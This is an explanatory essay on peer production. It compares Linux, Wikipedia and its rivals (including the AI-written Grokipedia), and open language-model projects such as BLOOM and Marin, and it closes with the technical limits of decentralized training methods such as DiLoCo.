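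Defenders of the older description reply that the money didn't change who owns Linux or who may take part. Contributors keep the copyright in what they write, so no company can buy all of it. The licence, the GNU General Public License, requires anyone who distributes a modified kernel to supply its source code on the same terms, though a company that modifies Linux only for its own servers can keep its changes private. Anybody may send a patch, and maintainers generally keep their position when they change jobs. A company that releases an open-weight model also gives away a finished product, but it alone decides what goes into the next one.

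This reply is good as far as the licence goes. Governance is less equal, as Corbet's figures for version 6.19 make clear.

| Employer | Changes written (%) | Maintainers' sign-offs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1 | 9.5 |
| Google | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Red Hat | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| AMD | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Microsoft | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Meta | 2.6 | 11.8 |
| Arm | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| None (unpaid) | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Unknown | 9.8 | 3.1 |

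Meta's employees wrote fewer than 3% of the changes but gave nearly 12% of the sign-offs, because Meta employs several important maintainers, including Kicinski. Unpaid developers, by contrast, hold few of the positions with authority over which changes are accepted. Even Microsoft, whose Windows still runs on most desktops, wrote slightly more of version 6.19 than Meta did.

Governments have some influence over the project too. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, removed about a dozen Russian developers from the official list of maintainers, and Torvalds defended the decision, citing sanctions. Those developers still had the right to copy the kernel and continue with their own version, but they would have had to do so without the several thousand people, most of them salaried, who keep changing the original.

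## How did Wikipedia overtake professionally edited encyclopedias?

Most changes to Wikipedia appear immediately and other people check them afterwards, whereas a Linux maintainer reads a patch before it enters the kernel. Wikipedia's founders first tried nearly the opposite approach, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two approaches.

Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched Nupedia, a free online encyclopedia, in March 2000. Wales's web company paid for it, and Sanger was the encyclopedia's salaried editor-in-chief. Volunteers who knew a subject wrote the articles. Editors, who with few exceptions had to hold PhDs, then took each article through seven steps: assignment, finding a lead reviewer, two reviews, two rounds of copy-editing and final approval. Nupedia finished 21 articles in its first year.

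In January 2001 Nupedia's founders started Wikipedia as a place to draft Nupedia articles. It was a wiki, a website whose pages any visitor can edit, and it had 200 articles after a month and about 18,000 after a year. Nupedia had completed 24 topics when its server crashed in September 2003, and nobody repaired the server.

Nupedia and Wikipedia had the same founders, the same funder, unpaid writers and text that anyone could copy. The comparison is imperfect because Wikipedia recruited its first writers from Nupedia's mailing list and many of its early articles were only a few sentences long. But those differences can't plausibly account for an 850-fold gap in the number of articles, and later attempts at expert review were slow too. Scholarpedia, a peer-reviewed encyclopedia that opened in 2006, had 1,816 articles by the end of 2022, a tenth of Wikipedia's first-year total.

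### Publish first, check later

An encyclopedia meets Benkler's conditions for peer production better than a kernel does, because an error in one article can't break another. Contributions can also be very small. Someone who notices a wrong date can correct it in under a minute, without an account, and see the result immediately.

Wikipedia can let anyone edit because damage is easier to repair than to cause. The software keeps every past version of a page, so an editor can undo vandalism with a click or two. Editors can also put pages on a personal watchlist that shows each new change. Since about 2010, a program called ClueBot NG has reversed obvious vandalism within seconds. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2007 that editors repaired 42% of damage before anyone was likely to have read it. Subtle falsehoods last longer. In 2005 an anonymous prankster linked the journalist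 John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations, and the claim stayed up for about four months.

Wikipedia also needed a way to settle arguments among strangers whose qualifications nobody could check. Under its rules, editors should support claims with published sources and describe disputed views neutrally. Someone editing an article on vaccines therefore doesn't have to be an expert, but does have to show what experts have published. This makes edits easier to review, but Wikipedia can't easily cover subjects that professionals haven't written about.

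### How accurate is it?

Nature published the best-known comparison of Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica in December 2005. Its reporters picked science topics covered on both encyclopedias' websites and sent pairs of articles to specialists without telling them which was which. In the 42 usable reviews, the specialists found eight serious errors, four in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per article.

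Britannica demanded a retraction in March 2006. It complained that Nature had stitched separate articles together and had sent some reviewers excerpts, which they criticized for leaving things out. Some of the text came from Britannica's yearbook or its encyclopedia for younger students. Britannica also disputed many of the alleged errors, which Nature hadn't checked, and pointed out that a third more errors was not a close result. Nature refused, replying that it had treated both encyclopedias the same way and that the reviewers, who didn't know the source, had no reason to be harsher on one.

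Nature's reply mostly answers the complaint about careless reviewers. It answers the complaint about excerpts less well, because cutting may harm a long, carefully built essay more than a loose collection of facts. The study covered only science, probably Wikipedia's best subject in 2005, and Britannica still came out somewhat ahead. Even so, it was surprising that a five-year-old encyclopedia without paid writers came anywhere near it. Wikipedia's editors then corrected all the errors on Nature's list within about five weeks.

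Later studies suggest that Wikipedia is strong on facts and less reliable in what it includes and how it presents it.

- In 2008 the librarian Lucy Holman Rector checked nine history articles and judged 80% of Wikipedia's statements accurate, against 95% or more in the reference works she compared.
- In 2012 the e-learning company Epic and researchers at Oxford had academics rate 22 anonymized articles in English, Spanish and Arabic. Wikipedia did better than its rivals on accuracy and references, though the sample was small and the Wikimedia Foundation paid for the study.
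- In 2014 German pharmacologists compared Wikipedia with standard textbooks on 100 drugs that medical students learn. They found its information 99.7% accurate but only 84% complete.
- In 2018 the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu published a much larger comparison, of 3,918 pairs of articles on American politics. Wikipedia's wording leaned further towards the Democrats than Britannica's, but the gap shrank in articles that editors had revised many times.

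Greenstein and Zhu's last result fits the idea that many editors gradually correct one another. It also implies that articles with few editors, which are most articles, don't get this benefit.

### Where it is weak

Wikipedia is far larger in some languages than in others. At the end of 2025 it had over 66 million articles in 342 languages, according to the Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026). The English edition alone had about 7 million articles and more than 5 billion words, over a hundred times as many words as Britannica's last printed edition. Hindi had about 160,000 articles for some 600 million speakers, and Swahili 80,000 for 100 million. Those figures come from *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), an essay by a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board.

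Article counts can be misleading. The second-largest Wikipedia edition is in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, because the linguist Sverker Johansson wrote a program that generates articles in it. On Scots Wikipedia, an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles before a Reddit user pointed this out in 2020. A group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian edition for most of the 2010s and blocked editors who objected to its whitewashing of the country's wartime fascist regime. Making edits easy to reverse protects an encyclopedia only if enough independent people are watching, and in a small edition a determined clique can make most of the reversals.

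The English edition has more people to watch contested subjects, but it has had to become less open. Only editors with at least 500 edits and accounts at least 30 days old may change articles on topics such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Coverage also reflects who edits. Surveys have consistently found that a large majority of editors are men, and only about a fifth of English Wikipedia's biographies are about women.

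### What happened to the rivals

Wikipedia gets too much of the credit for ending printed encyclopedias. Britannica sold about 120,000 sets in the United States in 1990 and only 40,000 in 1996, five years before Wikipedia existed. The cause was cheap encyclopedias on CD-ROM, above all Microsoft's Encarta, released in 1993, which many buyers got free with a new computer. Britannica stopped printing in 2012, when print made up less than 1% of its revenue, and now earns most of its money from products for schools.

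Wikipedia more clearly displaced Encarta. By January 2009 Wikipedia received 97% of American visits to online encyclopedias, and Encarta, in second place, received about 1%. Microsoft announced Encarta's closure two months later. Paid staff had to keep Encarta's tens of thousands of articles up to date, while Wikipedia was free to read and had 2.7 million articles in English alone. Wikipedia had passed 100,000 English articles in January 2003, so it overtook its professional rivals in size in only two years. It took several more to come close in quality, but breadth and price probably mattered more to most readers.

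Google tried to improve on the volunteer model with Knol, which it opened in July 2008. Authors signed and controlled their articles and could take a share of the advertising revenue. Because of that control, several people could publish competing articles on the same subject with little reason to combine their work, and a reader who spotted a mistake usually had to leave the correction to the author. Knol reached 100,000 articles within six months, but they included a lot of copied and promotional text. In late 2011 Google announced that it would close Knol.

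Google changed ownership and payment at the same time with Knol, and the payments were small, so Knol doesn't prove that payment drives out good contributors. But money was a sensitive subject among Wikipedia's volunteers. In 2002 much of the Spanish edition's community left to start a separate encyclopedia, partly because Sanger had mentioned possible advertising, which Wikipedia has never carried. The licence let them take all the articles with them, just as Linux developers can take the kernel.

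Wikipedia's writers are unpaid, but the site still costs money to run. The Wikimedia Foundation spent about $178 million in the year to June 2024, mostly on salaries and grants. Internet hosting cost only about $3 million.

### Why the number of editors fell

The number of people making at least five edits a month on English Wikipedia peaked at about 51,000 in 2007, fell to about 31,000 by 2013, and has been fairly stable since. The decline began in about the same year as BOINC's, but researchers have found causes specific to Wikipedia.

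In 2009 Bongwon Suh and colleagues at the Palo Alto Research Center noted that editors were reversing a growing share of changes, especially those of occasional contributors. They suggested that Wikipedia was running out of easy subjects, so more people were competing over the same articles. Testing a different explanation in 2013, Aaron Halfaker and colleagues rated samples of newcomers from different years and found that the proportion who arrived in good faith had hardly changed since 2006. But good-faith newcomers had become much more likely to have their first edits reversed, often by someone using a semi-automatic anti-vandalism tool, and people whose first edits were reversed were less likely to stay.

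Halfaker's explanation is better supported because it accounts for which newcomers left. The two explanations are compatible, since editors naturally have less patience for clumsy additions when an encyclopedia has fewer gaps. The tools did solve a real problem, because vandalism was growing with Wikipedia's popularity in 2007 and experienced editors couldn't have kept up by hand.

The Minnesota researchers found that 0.1% of Wikipedia's editors had written nearly half of the words that readers saw. The programmer Aaron Swartz had argued in 2006 that counting edits exaggerates the role of insiders, because outsiders often write the substance of an article and insiders tidy it up. This is a good objection to edit counts, but the Minnesota finding is based on words that readers saw.

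The number of people who currently edit Wikipedia depends on the definition. Seets and colleagues report more than 600,000 accounts across all languages with at least one edit in the past 30 days. In a draft plan published in April 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation estimates about 273,000 editors, or 0.02% of readers. The larger figure probably counts some people once for each language they edit. According to Henner, new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while edits rose by 37%. He concludes that fewer people are doing more of the work, which is plausible, but dividing edits by new accounts doesn't measure how evenly editors share the work.

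### Grokipedia

On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok. It opened with 885,279 articles, whereas Nupedia had published 21 in its first year. Much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia and found that 56% of the articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice also repeated whole passages from Wikipedia, including a typo.

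The articles that Grok rewrote more freely were much longer and had worse sources. Of these articles, 11.7% cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia's blacklist is a biased measure, and Triedman is a part-time contractor for the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm. But the pair also used outside reliability ratings, which put 21% of Grokipedia's citations and 27% of Wikipedia's in the better range.

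Academic sources are harder to compare. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among the hundred that Grokipedia cites most, and two among Wikipedia's top hundred. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) classified the citations in matched articles and found a smaller academic share on Grokipedia. That held for 88% of the pairs in a set of 200 core topics from September 2026. Classifying citations is more informative, because a list of top websites misses scholarly sources spread over many smaller sites.

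In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), the journalist Bill Adair checked the articles about himself. Wikipedia's 700-word article had no errors, while Grokipedia's 5,600-word article had 32, and a second Grokipedia article confused him with a baseball manager of the same name. This is a tiny sample, but few people are better placed to catch the errors. Adair also thought that Wikipedia's article dwelt on trivial events and left out criticism of his work, and that AI was good at finding details human editors miss.

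Grokipedia had over 6 million articles by August 2026, but nobody was maintaining them. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found no decision on a reader's correction after 24 April. The article on SpaceX still didn't mention that the company had gone public in June. Updates resumed in late September. While the system worked, Grok had typically ruled on suggestions within minutes, faster than most human editors could. When the reviews stopped, readers couldn't correct articles themselves, whereas on Wikipedia any of them could have added the missing fact.

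Grokipedia isn't yet a serious competitor for readers. DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate that it received 6.7 million visits in June 2026, while about 1.5 billion devices visit Wikipedia each month.

### Losing readers to AI answers

Chatbots and search engines that answer questions directly are a bigger threat to Wikipedia, and they rely heavily on its text. The available figures measure different things.

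| Measure | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views, all Wikimedia sites | 2016 to 2025 | −9% | Henner |
| Human page views, Wikipedia | March–August 2024 to March–August 2025 | −8% | Wikimedia Foundation |
| Visits, Similarweb's estimate | 2022 to 2025 | −23% | Henner |

The Foundation calculated the 8% fall by recounting its traffic after finding that a surge of apparent readers from Brazil in May 2025 was bots imitating people, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025). The Foundation blames AI answers and people's move to social video for the fall, but the drop alone doesn't show what caused it.

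Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, isolated one cause. Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries above the search results, to all American users in May 2024, but not to users in Germany or France until 2025. The two researchers compared search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles. The English average fell from 4,222 visits a month to 3,559, or to 84.3% of its earlier level. The German average fell to 89.2%. If English traffic would otherwise have fallen as much as German traffic, the effect of the summaries is

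0.843 / 0.892 ≈ 0.945

or a loss of about 5.5%. The comparison with French gave 4.8%. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the loss among American readers could have been as high as 13 or 14%. Google disputes the measure of search visits that the study used, according to Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. The figures also stop in December 2024, before the summaries reached most of Europe.

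The German fall of almost 11% shows that AI Overviews weren't the only thing reducing traffic, though part of the fall may be seasonal. Henner thinks AI is speeding up an older change, in which younger people scroll through short videos instead of searching. The pattern by subject suggests that readers are also getting explanations elsewhere, such as from chatbots or videos. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, published an analysis of views since 2016 in eight languages, which found that views of articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology had fallen by 43% to 85%, while biographies and geography had lost less than 10% in half of the languages.

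When Wikipedia loses readers, it eventually loses editors, because people usually start editing after noticing a mistake in something they are reading. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) found that after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, new and popular articles that resembled its answers lost more views and edits than other articles. The Wikimedia Foundation says that nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically come through Google, and its plan for 2026–27 treats the loss of that traffic as permanent.

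## What did the BLOOM collaboration achieve with donated computing?

In 2021 about a thousand researchers, most of them unpaid, formed a collaboration called the BigScience workshop to build a large language model in a way closer to Wikipedia's than to a company's. The workshop released BLOOM in July 2022. It has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than the 175 billion of OpenAI's GPT-3.

The French supercomputer Jean Zay did all of BLOOM's training, and volunteers supplied their work rather than their computers. People sometimes describe BLOOM as trained on volunteers' computers, like a SETI@home for AI. Press coverage may have caused some of the confusion. BigDATAwire (2022) called BigScience "a group of over 1,000 volunteers", which is fair but easy to misread. Petals, a later offshoot of BigScience, probably added to it, because Petals links volunteers' computers over the internet,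 though only to run the finished model. Few people could run BLOOM alone. InfoQ (2022) reports that it needed eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 chips to run at a normal speed.

### What a thousand researchers did

BigScience grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and GENCI and IDRIS, which respectively own and operate the Jean Zay supercomputer. More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them. Contributors lived in 38 countries and formed 30 working groups on subjects from engineering to law.

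Volunteers could share the work of collecting text almost as easily as that of writing encyclopedia articles. Any three participants fluent in a language could add it to the list of languages if they promised to choose its sources and guide the processing. Participants found 252 sources through online hackathons and similar efforts. Fluent speakers also set the filters that removed spam and garbled pages, since a threshold that suits English may throw away good Vietnamese text. The hand-picked sources didn't supply enough text for such a big model, so 38% of the final 1.6 terabytes came from a general web crawl.

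Other work was harder to divide. The groups needed to settle the rules for using people's data, then find sources, then clean them. But the training slot on Jean Zay set a deadline for the text, so the groups did many of these steps at the same time, with mixed results. BigScience wasn't a legal entity, so it couldn't pay anyone, and it tried to make decisions by consensus. When a deadline approached without consensus, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to the problem. Two of its employees managed the project, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved as much without the company's help.

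They also say that far fewer people, made up of the engineers and some of the modelling groups, could have trained a similar multilingual model on an existing web dataset. Most of the other participants worked on widening the range of languages and on law, ethics and documentation. These are real achievements, but the extra people did little to make the model more capable.

### A hundred and seventeen days on Jean Zay

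The training ran from 11 March to 6 July 2022, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, on a grant of computing worth about €3 million. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the training used 384 A100 chips in 48 groups of eight, with four more groups in reserve. One or two chips failed each week. Spare machines took over automatically, and the program saved its progress every three hours, so failures caused little delay.

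The model read 366 billion tokens, in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The rule of thumb for training compute gives

6 × (1.76 × 10^11) × (3.66 × 10^11) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI had used about 3.1 × 10^23 for GPT-3. SETI@home's volunteers needed more than 14 years to reach a total of the same order.

Some accounts give a much larger number of computing hours. GENCI's *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022) reports five million, which BigDATAwire describes as CPU-hours. A run of 384 chips for 117 days comes to 1.08 million chip-hours, almost exactly the total that Le Scao and colleagues report. The larger number may cover the whole grant or count hours in another unit. The final run caused only about 37% of the carbon emissions from BigScience's computing, so the other experiments and tests probably used more computing than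 the run itself.

Volunteers' machines couldn't have trained BLOOM in the same way. Each batch held about four million tokens, so the chips had to exchange gradients roughly 87,000 times, or once every two minutes. Each group of eight chips had four 100-gigabit-per-second links to the others. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need about 39 hours to send one gradient, even at two bytes per number.

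### Level with GPT-3, behind its successors

BLOOM matched GPT-3 in size and, on English tests, roughly matched the original GPT-3 in accuracy. The best evidence is HELM, a set of tests from Stanford University in which many models answered the same English questions, with five worked examples before each one. According to Le Scao and colleagues' summary of the results, BLOOM was less accurate than OPT-175B, an open-weight model of almost the same size that Meta had released two months before BLOOM, and less accurate than newer models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

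BigScience's own comparison with OPT was more favourable. On SuperGLUE, a selection of English reading and reasoning tasks, BLOOM generally did worse than OPT when given no worked example and as well or better when given one. But both models' average scores were close to random guessing on most of these tasks, so this is weak evidence that BLOOM matched OPT. HELM is more convincing because it covers more tasks and outsiders ran it.

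The differences between the models are clearer on programming problems. HumanEval tests a model by having it write short programs and running each one to see whether it works. The table shows how often at least one attempt was correct.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | One attempt (%) | 100 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 | 11.6 | 27.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 | 15.4 | 41.2 |
| BLOOM | 176 | 15.5 | 55.5 |
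| Codex | 12 | 28.8 | 72.3 |

BLOOM has nine times as many parameters as GPT-NeoX, but it solved barely more programming problems when each model had one attempt. With a hundred attempts, it did clearly better. Codex, which OpenAI had trained further on code alone, was far ahead of both with a fifteenth of BLOOM's parameters.

BLOOM was strongest where its builders had put in the most volunteer effort. It summarized texts in several languages better than OPT did. It also translated Hindi into English better than a small system Meta had built only for translation, scoring 35.1 against 27.9 on a standard scale. But the effort couldn't make up for missing text. The collection held only 90 megabytes of Yoruba, and BLOOM's translations from English into Yoruba scored 2.6, which is close to useless.

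BLOOM appeared about two years after GPT-3. By then OpenAI had moved on to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, so BLOOM's lag behind the best models of mid-2022 was longer than two years.

### Why the size didn't help more

BLOOM was too big for the amount of text it read. In late March 2022, less than three weeks into the run, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published their Chinchilla study, which asked how best to spend a fixed amount of training compute. They found that developers should increase parameters and tokens together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. BLOOM had 2.1. If N is the number of parameters and the model reads 20N tokens, then

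training compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

BLOOM's 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP could have trained a model of about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. But BigScience couldn't change the model's size halfway through training, and its full dataset had only 341 billion tokens. It added 25 billion tokens, or about 7%, by repeating some of the text.

GPT-3 and OPT had the same flaw, so it can't explain why BLOOM trailed OPT. The choice of languages probably does, because HELM tests English and only about 30% of BLOOM's training text was English, while OPT's was mostly English. BigScience had also added a component that steadied the training, even though its experiments on smaller models showed that the component made them worse at tasks they hadn't been trained on. The engineers accepted this loss because an early test model with 104 billion parameters had repeatedly broken down.

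The other gap was instruction tuning, a further round of training on examples of questions and good answers. Without it, a model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. BigScience first released BLOOM without instruction tuning. It later tuned the model on 13 billion tokens of tasks in 46 languages, about 4% of the amount used in pretraining, and called the result BLOOMZ. On tests of reasoning in several languages, BLOOM had scored close to chance and BLOOMZ scored well above it. Programming didn't improve, probably because the added tasks involved writing little code.

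Within seven months of BLOOM's release, a model a thirteenth of its size had almost certainly overtaken it. In February 2023 Meta introduced LLaMA and reported that its 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests, while BLOOM was only level with GPT-3 in English. That LLaMA version was trained on a trillion tokens and used about a fifth of BLOOM's training compute.

### EleutherAI's borrowed chips

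EleutherAI, a much smaller group, had already built GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. It started in 2020 as a chat group of volunteers who wanted to make an open equivalent of GPT-3. Le Scao and colleagues call it the only non-corporate organization outside China that was developing large language models before BigScience. Google lent it the chips for GPT-J, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied those for GPT-NeoX. EleutherAI had considered pooling volunteers' computers but decided against it, mainly because of slow connections and the risk of sabotage.

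EleutherAI never trained a model as large as GPT-3 because it never had enough chips. Meta used part of EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile, to train OPT, and BigScience built its testing software on the group's own. Other projects could copy the data and software as freely as a Linux driver, but each new large model needs its own training compute.

### Marin

The most ambitious recent test of donated computing is Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024. Its developers publish their code, data and experiments, including failures, as they work. They announce each experiment in advance, and outsiders can comment or propose changes. BigScience also published its logs during training, according to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), but Marin publishes nearly everything as the work happens.

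Marin first trained a model of 8 billion parameters on chips that Google donated. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) reports that it matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on 16 of 19 tests. Marin trained its next model, with 32 billion parameters, on spare chips that Google could take back at any time. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that one person kept the training going on most days. The training became unstable, and the team had to change the model's design partway through and move to more reliable hardware. Hall concluded that one employee and leftover computing could take the project no further. Marin then joined Open Athena, a nonprofit, and grew from one full-time employee to ten.

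Marin is still less of a collaboration than BigScience was. Open Athena employs all the engineers who work on Marin full-time. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) says that researchers from outside Open Athena and Stanford made substantial contributions for the first time to Snowball, a model Marin released in October 2026, and he names three of them. Marin also gets its text from others. In *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, Held (2026) counts 152 open datasets, with most of the volume from a handful of laboratories. BigScience asked fluent speakers to choose sources, whereas Marin ran about 1,000 small training experiments to estimate which mixture of text gives the best test scores.

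Snowball shows how much a small team can now do with modest computing. It used 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of BLOOM's total, and Feuer judges it about as good as gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Snowball's average rank across Marin's tests was 8.1 and gpt-oss's was 8.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. This is the developers' own estimate, and the comparison excludes all larger models, including the companies' best.

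The largest run began in August 2026 on 768 Nvidia chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, using them from mid-July to the end of November would be worth about $10 million. The date of the gift determined much of the design, as it had for BLOOM. The team needed a finished model by December, so it planned for about 25 days of preparation, 80 of training and 15 in reserve, and chose a model it could train in that time.

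The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. Each layer contains 384 small networks, and a router picks eight of them for each token, so the model can store more without needing more arithmetic per token. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports that the 768 chips reached 21.5% of their theoretical speed, partly because they have to pass tokens to and from the chips that hold the chosen networks.

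Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) reports that pretraining finished on 5 November 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. That was almost four weeks before the date given in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Open Athena had also published a prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts text. Marin's two previous mixture-of-experts models had come within 1% of similar predictions. No comparison with other developers' models seems to have appeared by early December, and the model still needs instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. That stage may be harder for an open project because, according to Feuer, there is very little good public data for reinforcement learning.

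### How far behind the frontier

For a mixture of experts, the rule of thumb counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Marin's run therefore took 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. (Huxiu gives 2.7 × 10^24 for the slightly longer run that Marin had planned.)

| Model | Date | Parameters used per token (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
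|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | 300 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Google's PaLM | April 2022 | 540 | 780 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 | 366 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | 13 | 1,000 | 7.8 × 10^22 |
| Snowball | October 2026 | 2 | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About 10^27 |
| Marin 535B | November 2026 | 23 | 18,000 | 2.5 × 10^24 |

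BLOOM used about a sixth as much training compute as PaLM, the largest published run of its time. Marin's new model used about a four-hundredth as much as GPT-6 Astra. Between the two projects, the biggest donation grew about sixfold, while frontier training compute grew about four hundredfold. Marin's run is roughly the size of PaLM's, so it is about four and a half years behind the frontier in raw compute.

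The lag in quality should be much shorter, because Marin uses better methods than Google had in 2022 and its model was trained on 23 times as many tokens as PaLM. But companies can combine Marin's published methods with their own unpublished ones. A ten-person team trained a model of this size almost without incident, but it was short of chips, and OpenAI had more than a hundred times as many for Astra.

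### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organizations, proposes in *Project Tapestry* (2026) that companies, universities and governments pool their computing to train one open model, while each keeps its own data on its own machines. Each could then adapt the model to its own language, laws or industry. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, is the project's chief science adviser. Unlike BLOOM and Marin, Tapestry would use decentralized training.

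Tapestry is so far a plan. The AI Alliance said it was not a finished system and called a founding workshop in Paris for 7 and 8 May 2026 to settle the design and schedule. The Alliance was still looking for engineers, governments and computing providers, and no training run seems to have followed.

The announcement presents the science as ready and coordination as the only remaining problem. BigScience found coordination hard even with one supercomputer, one deadline and a company whose staff could step in. Tapestry's members would also have to agree on when to run their machines, which data to use and who pays when one of them drops out.

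## Why is a language model hard to train over the internet?

Project Tapestry's members would have to train one model on machines in different countries, and the standard method is far too slow for that. Under data parallelism, the nodes have to exchange full-sized gradients after every batch. Epoch AI estimated how long this would take over home connections for a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 steps. At every step, a node has to send a 32-bit number for each parameter and receive one back. At 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s), a typical home upload speed, one step takes

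2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 ÷ (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds

Each exchange would take about 8 days, so the whole run would take more than 5,000 years. Downloads are usually faster than uploads, but even instant downloads would only halve the total. Finishing each exchange within ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million parameters, less than half the size of GPT-2 from 2019.

Data centres avoid this because the cables between their chips carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Even so, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that in a three-month run above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the chips of the time would spend more time moving data than calculating. That threshold is about 20 times the compute used in GPT-6 Astra's run.

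### Exchanging updates less often

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". All nodes start with the same parameters, θ. Each one then trains its own copy on its own text for H steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others. At the end, node m works out how far its copy has moved:

Δ_m = θ(start) − θ_m(after H steps)

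The nodes exchange these differences, average them, and treat the average as one large gradient. They apply it to the starting parameters in a single outer step, and every node continues from the result. The outer step also has momentum, so it carries over part of the direction of earlier outer steps. Douillard's team found that this gave much better models than simply averaging the copies.

Exchanging updates once every 100 steps cuts the traffic a hundredfold, but the copies of the model drift apart during the steps between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the more of these inner steps the copies take, the less closely their averaged update matches the one that constant synchronization would have produced. Still, according to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's developers went up to 500 inner steps with only a slight loss of quality. Charles, Teston and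 colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, found that long gaps between exchanges harm larger models less than smaller ones.

Home connections are still too slow to train a frontier-sized model with DiLoCo alone. Charles and colleagues simulated training a 671-billion-parameter model on nodes that need 20 seconds of computing per step. For the nodes to spend half their time computing, ordinary data parallelism needs a connection of 324 gigabits per second. DiLoCo with 300 inner steps needs 1.7 gigabits per second, which is 28 times Epoch AI's figure for home upload speed.

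A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids sending all the traffic at once by dividing the parameters into fragments and synchronizing each at a different step. The nodes also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late.

### The penalty for adding nodes

DiLoCo works less well with more nodes. Charles and colleagues measured this with the loss, a model's average error in predicting text. They used the same total amount of text for every run of a given model size, so with eight nodes, each node trained on an eighth of it. With eight nodes, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two nodes, a 10-billion-parameter model had a slightly lower loss than with ordinary training.

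With four nodes, the penalty didn't disappear in the larger models. It was 0.3% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.2% at 4 billion and 0.3% at 10 billion. Based on the curves that Charles's team fitted to the smaller models, it should have reached zero at roughly 4 billion. The team used predicted settings for the two largest models instead of searching for the best ones, so better tuning might have removed the penalty.

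Small differences in loss are expensive to make up. Epoch AI calculates from these results that going from one node to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so that a run would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. If the penalty keeps growing at the same rate, then since 8^0.195 ≈ 1.5, a network of 10,000 nodes would need

10,000^0.195 ≈ 6

times as much compute as a data centre. This is a long extrapolation from tests with at most eight nodes.

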